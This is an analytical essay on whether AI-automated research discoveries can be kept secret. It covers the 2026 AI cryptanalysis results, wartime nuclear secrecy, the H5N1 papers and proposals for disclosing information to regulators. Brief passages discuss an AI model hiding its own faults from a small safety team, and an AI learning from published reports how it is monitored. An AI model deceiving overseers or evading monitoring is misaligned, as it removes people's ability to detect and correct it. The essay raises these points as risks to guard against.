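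Tacit knowledge matters more for stolen training methods. A document may describe a method correctly and still leave out which data to discard, how to tell early that a training run is going wrong, or which promising ideas have already failed. Researchers learn these things by working on large models. A rival who has only the document may need months to work them out, so hiring one of the researchers would often be more useful than stealing their files.

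A system that automates AI research would weaken this protection too. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on people holding the skill, and people take years to train and eventually retire. If a model has learned to diagnose a failing training run, that skill is in its weights, and a thief who copies them gets the skill at once. The thief would still lack the developer's data and internal tools. A system that learned its skills on computers also might not be able to diagnose why a laboratory culture keeps dying, so a group that wanted a biological weapon would still face many of the problems that Aum Shinrikyo failed to solve.

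## Does automated research make dangerous discoveries easier or harder to keep secret?

Automated research lets a company make a dangerous discovery with far fewer people, so fewer people can leak it. But anyone with a similar AI may be able to make the same discovery by asking the same question. The discoveries about encryption that AI companies made in late 2026 are an early test of both effects.

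### Fewer people, but more to steal

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt, and each solution took an average of three hours of compute. A few employees could set up a run like this. Without AI, the company would have needed specialists in every field the problems covered, and each specialist would have known some of the results.

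If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a secret each year, a group of 20 has a 90% chance of keeping it for five years, while a group of 500 has an 8% chance.

However, checking a result can take more people than finding it. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find better attacks on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, and on a weakened research version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

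Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that AI models can produce real results but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real. A model can write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But the computer confirms only that the proof establishes a particular statement, and it often takes a human expert to tell whether that is the right statement.

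Malicious actors can sometimes do without these experts. Green points out that the HAWK attack was easy to check, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone could see whether it recovered the keys. Someone who wanted to use such an attack could test it on their own keys and tell nobody, but a company that wanted to protect people would have to tell the makers of the affected software, and probably a government. So automation helps most to keep a discovery secret when the discoverer intends to exploit it.

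Automated research also leaves more for a thief to copy. Klaus Fuchs had to understand the atomic bomb before he could describe it to the Soviet Union. An AI project stores its prompts, reasoning and finished proofs or programs in files, so a thief can take a complete result without understanding it. These files are far smaller than a model's weights. Under a transfer limit of one megabyte per second, copying a model's weights would take weeks, but copying a ten-megabyte proof would take only ten seconds. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that thieves might steal new code-breaking methods from AI companies, whose systems have recently proved vulnerable to hackers.

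A thief who has the model's weights may not need the research files, because the thief can ask the model the same question again. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. Finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the prices of Sol, an earlier model, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure seems to exclude the cost of the problems OpenAI tried but failed to solve.

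### Asking another model the same question

Outsiders soon repeated at least one of Astra's ten results without access to Astra. Sol and Anthropic's model Fable both proved, in ordinary chat windows, that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in one branch of algebra. thezvi concludes that existing models could have solved some of these problems if somebody had asked them. The repeated proof doesn't show that they could have solved the other nine.

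Something similar happened when an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to the essay *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician then reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use. By then, everyone knew the conjecture was false. Some have suggested that Erdős's authority had led earlier mathematicians to look for a proof instead of a counterexample, so the announcement removed an obstacle.

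Two companies can also reach the same result at about the same time. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP is different from VNP, a statement about how hard certain calculations are. It is unclear whether one company hurried to publish because it had heard of the other's proof, but neither could have kept the result secret alone.

Publishing only part of a result may not keep the rest secret. In the autumn, a group of physicists released the Lean code of an OpenAI proof about quantum physics but planned to withhold a 1,147-page explanation while they worked through it. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, which is highly critical of OpenAI's claims about the proof, reports that within hours other groups began using AI agents to write similar explanations. These groups had the complete proof, so their task was much easier than finding it.

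All these examples come from mathematics, where a model can do the whole job on a computer. A rival who heard that an AI had designed a dangerous virus would still need a laboratory to test whether their own AI's design worked. Encryption is much closer to mathematics, so AI should make secrets about encryption easier to rediscover than secrets about biology.

### How word of the encryption discoveries got out

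Large quantum computers, which nobody has yet built, could break much of today's encryption, and researchers publish estimates of how large they would have to be. In *My Christmas gift* (2025), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing these estimates, and said they might already have done so. He compared them to the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who estimated in March 1940 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the answer to the military instead of a journal.

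On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately shared new results on lattices with several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions. Some newer encryption relies on lattice problems because researchers think even quantum computers can't solve them. Other researchers learned of the finding after a workshop on lattices held the next day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, NPR reports in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

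Rumours of a much more serious discovery soon circulated. On 24 November, Aaronson wrote that he had heard "many, many rumors" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a fast way to factor large numbers. Such a method would break RSA, which depends on factoring being hard. In a post the next day, he said he was "virtually certain" that the laboratories had results that would break some of today's encryption. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports his caveats that he did not know what the results were and that what he had heard might have changed as people repeated it. He later added that the results he was nearly certain of fell far short of a fast factoring method.

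Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, had heard about three possible breakthroughs, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. One concerned factoring, another elliptic curves, which protect Bitcoin and much other internet traffic, and the third Ring-LWE, a lattice problem.

On 27 November, Aaronson said he had specific information that the laboratories would soon publish a major theoretical advance that did not endanger systems in use. He had no such information about the more alarming rumours, but felt he had to take them seriously.

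Two days later, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and people were speculating that Anthropic was about to announce a breakthrough. Weis then said that the group was independent and his post was not an announcement. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the group has 21 members from universities and industry, who serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a weakness in encryption, inform the people it affects and prepare for further weaknesses.

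The AI writer Andrew Curran inferred from the MIT workshop and the new group that Claude had made an advance against lattice-based encryption that could not yet break systems in use. He expected an announcement as early as Monday 30 November, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. He was right about all of this without seeing the results. But many people were guessing that weekend, and others were badly wrong. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, quotes a post warning that if the factoring rumours were true, anyone could intercept traffic between people and the websites they visit.

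Anthropic's unpublished draft had also begun to circulate. It appeared late one evening in a Slack channel for encryption experts, according to Omni's *Så orsakade Claude kaos och panik i krypteringsvärlden*, which summarises a Fast Company report. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi obtained a copy, though it is unclear whether Anthropic meant him to have one. On 30 November he said publicly that the result was very significant but did not affect RSA, or Bitcoin and Ethereum as people currently use them. Three other researchers who had reviewed the findings described them anonymously to NPR, which published details before Anthropic released the papers that night.

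The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) cites experts who said the lack of information during the wait had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. Kobeissi later asked why Anthropic had left it "up to random folks like me" to reassure people.

The existence and subject of the lattice results leaked within two weeks, but most of the public learned the mathematics only hours before publication, if at all. This is a weak test of how well such a group can keep a secret, because Anthropic was about to publish and anyone who knew the attack was impractical had little reason to think talking about it would hurt anyone. People might be more careful with a method that could empty bank accounts, though a spy would also try harder to get it.

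### What did Anthropic publish?

One of Anthropic's four papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The method beats earlier attacks only for keys far larger than any in use.

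For example, suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps, and a new one takes 2^(1000 + n/2). The new attack is faster once n is above 2,000. But if real keys are only size 500, the old attack takes 2^500 steps and the new one takes 2^1250, so the discovery makes real keys no easier to break.

The review group found that the actual attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the lowest security levels of the two standards. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group also found no new way for ordinary computers to break mainstream lattice-based encryption.

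Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra patterns make encryption more efficient. Anthropic said its results slightly lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. But it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods available, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The review group expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical.

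No independent mathematician had checked the proofs when Anthropic released them. A computer had checked the Lean versions, but only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the papers. Green thinks this comparison often needs experts. The group described its own assessment as initial.

### The findings that stayed secret

On Wednesday 2 December, about two days after the papers were published, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption in current use. It called these, together with quantum computing, a significant threat, and urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic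 Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said in a calmer joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. Both statements can be true. Replacing encryption takes years, and spies are already storing messages they hope to decrypt later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit widely may still be a reason to act now.

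Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Microsoft, then backed the government's call to switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that others had learned more than the public. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he said in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He called it a big deal and said he could not give all the details yet.

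By 4 December, the public knew very different amounts about the two sets of findings.

| | Anthropic's lattice results | The undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | AI companies that the government had not named |
| What they affect | Lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some encryption in current use, but the government had not said which |
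| Known practical effect | None on current systems | No immediate and widespread threat, according to the joint statement |
| What was public | Four papers and proofs in Lean | The existence of the findings |
| What was still secret | The model that produced them | The weaknesses, the methods and what an attack would cost |

Nobody had demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, despite the claim that someone had broken it, and the lattice results had nothing to do with factoring. The undisclosed findings could still include a weakness in RSA, since the government had not identified the systems. But a fast factoring method that ran on ordinary computers would be hard to reconcile with the joint statement.

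One possible source of the rumour is a factoring algorithm that Google published on 25 November. Aaronson considered it an important theoretical result with no practical use against encryption. Early word of it could have turned into a story about breaking RSA, though nobody has shown that this happened.

The method behind the undisclosed findings had not become public by 4 December, so secrecy had worked in that respect. But that was only two days after the announcement, which is too soon to conclude much. A spy who had copied the method would also have good reason to stay silent.

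### How much does it help to know that a result exists?

A rival that knows a discovery exists can spend its effort on fewer questions. Suppose it can make 1,000 attempts with its own AI, and only one of 100 plausible questions leads to the discovery. With no hint about which one, it might try each question ten times. If it learns that the right question is one of five, it can try each one 200 times. The table shows its chance of making the discovery if the attempts are independent.

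| Chance that one attempt at the right question succeeds | Without the clue | With the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

The clue helps a rival with a good model a great deal, but hardly helps one with a poor model. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misses an idea once will often miss it again. This would lower the rival's chances of success, but a good model would still help.

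Knowing that a result exists also affects how long a rival keeps trying. After 100 failed attempts to find a weakness in encryption, a rival might reasonably conclude that there isn't one. But if a government has just announced that AI found such weaknesses, the rival has a reason to continue, as the Soviet government did after Hiroshima.

The NSA's warning was a vague clue of this kind. Only a few public-key systems protect most internet traffic, so a rival could have its AI examine all of them. A rival might also infer which systems are weak from the recommended remedy, but the NSA had already been recommending it because of quantum computers. The public doesn't know how serious the weaknesses are, so a rival could spend months rediscovering an attack as impractical as the lattice one.

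Rivals may have learned something even from the false rumours. Guillemet had heard about three breakthroughs, and only the lattice one resembled what Anthropic published. A human research team might have had to choose which of the three to pursue, but an AI that needs a few hours per attempt can try them all, so a mixture of true and false rumours hides less than it used to.

Failed attempts would be useful clues too. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks on encryption and give academic cryptographers access to their best models. Publishing failures would help defenders decide which encryption to trust, but it would also help rivals avoid approaches that don't work.

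How long the undisclosed findings stay secret may therefore depend mainly on who else has a good enough model. If the findings required the companies' best internal systems, a criminal group that can only download open-weight models might have to wait months or years to reproduce them, while a foreign AI laboratory with a model nearly as good as the American ones might need only weeks.

If an ordinary public model could have made the same discovery, as with the non-sofic groups, the NSA's announcement gave millions of people a reason to try. The companies can block such questions on their own services, but not on models that run on other people's computers.

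## When is secrecy worth its cost?

The NSA's warning about encryption gave rivals a clue, but it also gave the operators of sensitive networks a reason to act quickly. Most decisions about secrecy involve this trade-off. Secrecy keeps a discovery from attackers for a while, but also from people who could prepare a defence, notice a mistake or object to what the holder is doing.

### How to weigh a dangerous discovery

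*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable developer to work out the details alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information, and can arise even if that information is already public. Attackers have many possible ways to do harm and must work out which are effective, so a list of a country's worst weaknesses saves them effort.

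Withholding details removes only part of the danger, and clumsy censorship can add to it, as it did with the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*. *Spycatcher*, a book that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it in the 1980s.

Bostrom lists the hazards without weighing them against the benefits of information. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing a finding would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on what each side could do with it, whether attackers would soon discover it anyway, and whether a defence exists and can reach people in time.

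Suppose a researcher finds a browser flaw that criminals could use to cause $10 million of damage a month, and the browser's maker needs two months to get a fix to users. If the researcher publishes at once, the damage is about $20 million. If the researcher tells only the maker, and there is a 10% chance that criminals find the flaw during those two months, the expected damage is at most $2 million. If the researcher tells nobody, there will be no fix, and criminals who find the flaw three years later can use it until somebody works out what they are doing.

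If there is no fix, telling defenders achieves much less, and publishing does lasting damage. Secrecy may then be the best choice, even if it lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery.

| Finding | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Will others find it soon? | Can defenders act in time? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw | Large | Large | Often | Usually, within weeks | Tell the maker, then publish after the fix |
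| Flaw in old industrial equipment | Large | Moderate | Sometimes | Only over years | Tell the operators and withhold the details for longer |
| Way to make a virus more contagious | Large for skilled groups | Some, for monitoring and vaccines | Uncertain | Mostly not | Withhold the method, or don't do the experiment |
| Cheaper way to train AI | Large for anyone with enough chips | Small | Often | There is nothing to repair | Withhold it, but expect others to find it |

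Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, where a software maker can usually fix a flaw after it is published. Harmful uses of AI research may have no such fix. For example, if someone publishes a better way to generate persuasive lies, no software update will protect readers from them.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In early 1939, Leo Szilard wanted to keep German physicists from learning that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. He and several colleagues made this case to Niels Bohr, the most respected physicist among them. Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics, and that they would never produce nuclear energy anyway. According to Ord, Bohr thought the world's progress depended on completely open science. The campaign failed that spring, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results.

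If the physicists in Paris had stayed silent, they might not have gained much time, because others had already had the same idea and any good laboratory could try to count the neutrons. To keep the secret, Szilard would have needed nearly everyone in the field to cooperate.

Szilard was more successful in 1940. American physicists worked out in May that plutonium should fuel a bomb, and he persuaded one of them, Louis Turner, to hold back an article about it. German physicists had the same idea two months later, but Soviet physicists didn't learn of it for nearly three years, until spies reported it in 1943.

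Szilard's best-known success was keeping measurements of graphite secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi finished measurements showing that graphite would work. When Szilard asked him not to publish them, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but eventually agreed. A few months later Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water instead. The world's main source was a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

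In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that Fermi's silence led to the failure of the German bomb project, because Bothe's colleagues had no correct measurement of graphite to compare with his. The British experience gives this some support, since British scientists also measured graphite incorrectly and learned of their mistake when the Americans told them.

But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in 1940, in the American journal *Physical Review*, and German scientists seem to have missed it. They might have paid more attention to an article by Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize two years earlier. Some historians also think the Germans did find the error. In their account, another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced it to impurities in the graphite, and army officials stayed with heavy water because purer graphite would have cost too much.

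Germany also had other problems. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, compared with one or two tonnes for a heavy-water reactor. German physicists mostly arranged their uranium in layers, and did not try the more efficient lattice until February 1945. In 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme because it would take too long to affect the war and would use labour and materials needed for other weapons. Fermi's silence may have slowed the German reactor, but it probably did not determine whether Germany got a bomb.

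Even so, withholding the measurements was a good decision. Fermi had to wait for public credit, but the Americans could still share them with their British allies. When secrecy does so little harm, even a small chance of hindering an enemy can justify it.

Szilard also had to argue against his colleagues' interests, since Fermi and Joliot-Curie both wanted to publish their discoveries. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because publishing a method helps their competitors. When a company says a method is too dangerous to reveal, it may be right, but the claim deserves more scrutiny than Szilard's did.

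### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments, and the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing them in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

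The revised papers partly explain the reversal. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. Supporters of publication also argued that people who monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in nature. The board's original compromise had also proved impractical, because nobody had a system for giving the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Laws on exports and on access to government information made it hard to set one up quickly.

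Secrecy had also become less valuable by then. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the attempt to censor the papers had made them famous. Two teams had succeeded at about the same time, so a third might soon have succeeded too.

The case for publication was still much weaker than for a browser flaw, because monitoring of bird flu was patchy and a vaccine would have taken months to produce. The reversal was reasonable mainly because there was no way to share the papers selectively. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few groups have both the skill to use them and a wish to start a pandemic.

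US policy has since focused more on whether scientists should do such an experiment at all. The government stopped funding some research of this kind from 2014 to 2017. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy requiring scientists and their institutions to identify risky projects before starting them, and to plan how to communicate the results safely. On 5 May 2025, the day before this policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

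His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or contagious, in countries such as China and Iran. It suspended funding for such work elsewhere until a new policy was complete. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This threat has much less effect on privately funded laboratories, for which the order only called on officials to propose a strategy.

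Deciding beforehand whether to do an experiment avoids the problem the advisory board faced, because an experiment that nobody does produces no recipe to hide. Bostrom makes a similar point about military research, which produces information that an enemy can later steal. But if the experiment isn't done, scientists also lose whatever it would have taught them about natural pandemics.

### The case against secret AI projects

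Unlike a secret discovery that nobody relies on, a secret AI project affects people who don't know it exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against such projects in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to automate their research and quickly build even more powerful systems.

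Under those conditions, he thinks, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one could leak the secret. If the AI had a fault that led it to hide that fault, this group could easily conclude that it was safe.

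The history of the atomic bomb supports the claim that small, closed teams miss important errors. In three cases, a national programme missed something that outsiders already knew. Ord writes that the American programme spent two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons. A slow-neutron bomb would have blown itself apart before most of its uranium could react. The British pointed out this oversight to the Americans, who later corrected the British mistake about graphite. Soviet physicists corrected their own error about reactors using a clue from spies.

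Suppose each expert who examines a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular fault. If they work independently, there is a 3% chance that at least one of 30 experts will find it, and a 95% chance with 3,000 experts. Real experts often look in the same places, and outsiders usually see less than employees do, so the actual difference would be smaller.

A company could also have thousands of copies of its AI look for faults. This would help with ordinary programming errors, but the copies share the same blind spots. If the fault is that the model deceives people, the company could put very little trust in what the copies report.

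Kokotajlo's other objection would apply even if the AI worked perfectly, because a few leaders would control it without effective checks. He describes the danger of a coup by insiders, as well as smaller temptations. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear a trial once the public found out, and could ask their AI how to avoid one.

He also expects them to tell the president, which could make the project harder to challenge. If an employee revealed the project to a president who knew nothing about it, the president might shut it down, but a president who had already approved it would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

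Some safeguards can work inside a secret project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes several for the US government to adopt if it takes over AGI development. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an existing model more power. Staff could raise safety concerns through a formal process that had to resolve them, and could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. The team monitoring risks would be separate from the people managing them.

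These measures would give employees somewhere to report problems they noticed. They would help less with problems that nobody inside noticed. The board would also depend on Congress and the president respecting its authority, and Congress could hardly defend the board if it weren't allowed to see the board's decisions.

### Racing against a rival who isn't racing

Secrecy can also lead people to take risks to beat a competitor who has already given up. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. They didn't know that Germany had decided in 1942 not to pursue a full-scale bomb program. In late 1944 Allied investigators in Europe found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

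The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the first satellite. American analysts warned that the Soviet Union could have several hundred such missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles ready for use. The United States had about 40, and was already building many more because it had thought it was behind.

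Better information could have prevented some of this, though it would not always have been reassuring. The Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb in the 1940s and finished it before American intelligence expected. A state could therefore also make the opposite mistake of assuming that its rivals had given up.

It is similarly uncertain whether announcing advances in AI would make rivals race harder. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to make its most extreme efforts to steal it. In that case, a dramatic announcement could start a race. Kokotajlo expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever American companies announce. If he is right, an announcement changes little, and only an agreement between countries could slow the race.

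Neither guess is a good basis for accepting extreme risks, so it is worth spending a lot to find out what rivals are doing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project have its own division to track rivals' progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents, agree to report early warning signs, and develop ways to check that others keep their promises.

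Even a state that is clearly ahead may gain little by speeding up. Bostrom considers a country that can't keep its weapons technology secret for more than about one generation of weapons. If it invents new generations faster, its rival copies them faster, and both reach more destructive weapons sooner while the lead stays the same. An AI developer that can't stop theft or distillation could be in the same position. Speeding up would bring dangerous systems sooner for everyone and gain the developer little safety.

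### Does openness give rivals the methods?

Aschenbrenner thinks leaks are a much more urgent danger than secrecy. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that stolen methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. His worst case is the theft of a model that can automate AI research just as progress is about to accelerate. The thief could then start an intelligence explosion too, and both sides might skip safety work to stay ahead. He argues that the leader would have time to make its AI safe with a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months.

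He also thinks that companies could keep their methods secret if they tried. Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell, have secrets that an employee could pass to a competitor in an hour's conversation, yet many keep their advantage. Perhaps only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the important details of a new method. He argues that if all American companies accepted security that slowed research by 10%, the country could still keep most of its lead.

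Trading firms are an imperfect comparison because few of them have to withstand a foreign intelligence service's top-priority operation. This difference strengthens the case for protecting weights and methods. Kokotajlo also wants to keep the weights away from terrorists, but he favours telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them.

The main disagreement is over how much rivals learn when a company reveals what its AI can do. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he thinks they are racing anyway and have spies. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If foreign spies already know what a company's AI can do, secrecy mainly keeps that information from people in the company's own country.

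His argument is fairly strong for general information about progress. By autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was doing much of their research, so another such report would reveal little. The argument is weaker for a specific new result, because a rival with a good model can search for the result once it learns that one exists, and even the best spies don't learn everything immediately.

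Some of Kokotajlo's proposals are riskier than others. He proposes that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. If each researcher had a one in a thousand chance of misusing that access in a given year, about ten would do so. They could not copy a model's weights, but they could collect its answers to train another model or ask it for help with an attack. Publishing test scores would carry neither risk. A company could reduce the danger by starting with a few hundred researchers and blocking questions about weapons, though fewer people would then be looking for faults.

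### What should outsiders be told?

A company can protect its methods and still report what its systems can do, how it uses them and what has gone wrong. Different outsiders need different parts of this information.

| Information | What a rival could learn from it | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Everything needed to run the model | Nobody outside, except trusted operators who need them |
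| Training methods | How to build something similar | Auditors, when they need to check a claim |
| Test results for internal models | Which abilities are possible, and how far ahead the company is | The public, except for the most dangerous details |
| How much research AI does | Whether automation is worth the money | The public in outline, and regulators in detail |
| Incidents | Which protections failed | Regulators at once, and the public after the repair |
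| Protections against insiders | How to get around them | Regulators only |

Delaney and colleagues recommend putting the details about insiders in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a published description of a company's monitoring to evade it. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which they pay people to break into their systems.

The law already requires some of this. California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. They must also send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has very similar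 provisions on internal use.

The European Union's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers internal use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that sign it. They must tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including to develop other models, and what security measures protect it. They have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on how bad it is.

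These rules leave companies a lot of freedom. Delaney and colleagues note that the California and New York laws require a company to follow its own plan but set no minimum standard for the plan. Chan and colleagues find that current rules either don't adequately cover automated AI research or don't specify what companies should measure. They want governments and auditors to receive standard figures, such as the share of research contributions made by AI and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help outsiders estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

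Reports every three months could also be too slow. If AI progress became ten times as fast, one quarter would bring two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes extra reports whenever a model shows an ability from an agreed list, or whenever effective compute (which also counts gains from better methods) grows by a set amount. Under their safety policies in September 2025, OpenAI was to run new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Tenfold growth in effective compute would therefore trigger three rounds of tests at OpenAI and one at each of the others.

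Even a careful report can reveal something useful to rivals. Suppose a company's training efficiency usually improves by 20% a quarter and it then reports 100%. Its rivals would know that it had found something important, and might infer from its spending figures whether to look for it in experiments or in cheaper ways of running AI researchers. An unscheduled report would also be a clue. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send regulators a new safety argument within 14 days if a more dangerous model seriously undermines the old one. Publishing these reports immediately would show rivals roughly when each jump happened. Regulators could avoid this by publishing summaries on fixed dates.

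Removing a passage can be revealing too, as the editors of the Smyth Report discovered. A company that files a report every quarter gives rivals many versions to compare. Agreeing in advance which subjects always stay confidential would be safer, because an omission then wouldn't show that something has changed. Delaney and colleagues add that companies should consider what a misbehaving AI could learn from a report about how they monitor it.

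Confidential reports are also risky, because regulators can fail to keep them secure. *Situational Awareness* mentions the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, which had strong reasons to protect them. A regulator that collected the training methods of every leading company would be an attractive target for spies.

The most sensitive material could therefore stay at the company. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants. Such an inspector could check secret evidence without publishing it, as METR did at Anthropic. But the inspector would need a legal right to see the evidence, rather than depending on the company's consent.

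## What limits the harm once secrecy has failed?

Four things can still limit the harm after a malicious actor gets the weights of a model that can do AI research, the method for building one, or a dangerous discovery that such a model made. The actor may not have enough chips, defenders may fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, rival states may threaten to sabotage the actor's project, and governments may have agreed on limits that inspectors can check. Each works against some actors and hardly at all against others.

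### Keeping chips away from malicious actors

Weights are useless without chips to run them, and a stolen training method takes far more chips to use than a stolen model does. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make these chips, and officials can count and locate them, which they can't do with ideas. But chip controls do nothing about a discovery that works on an ordinary computer, such as a way to break into widely used software.

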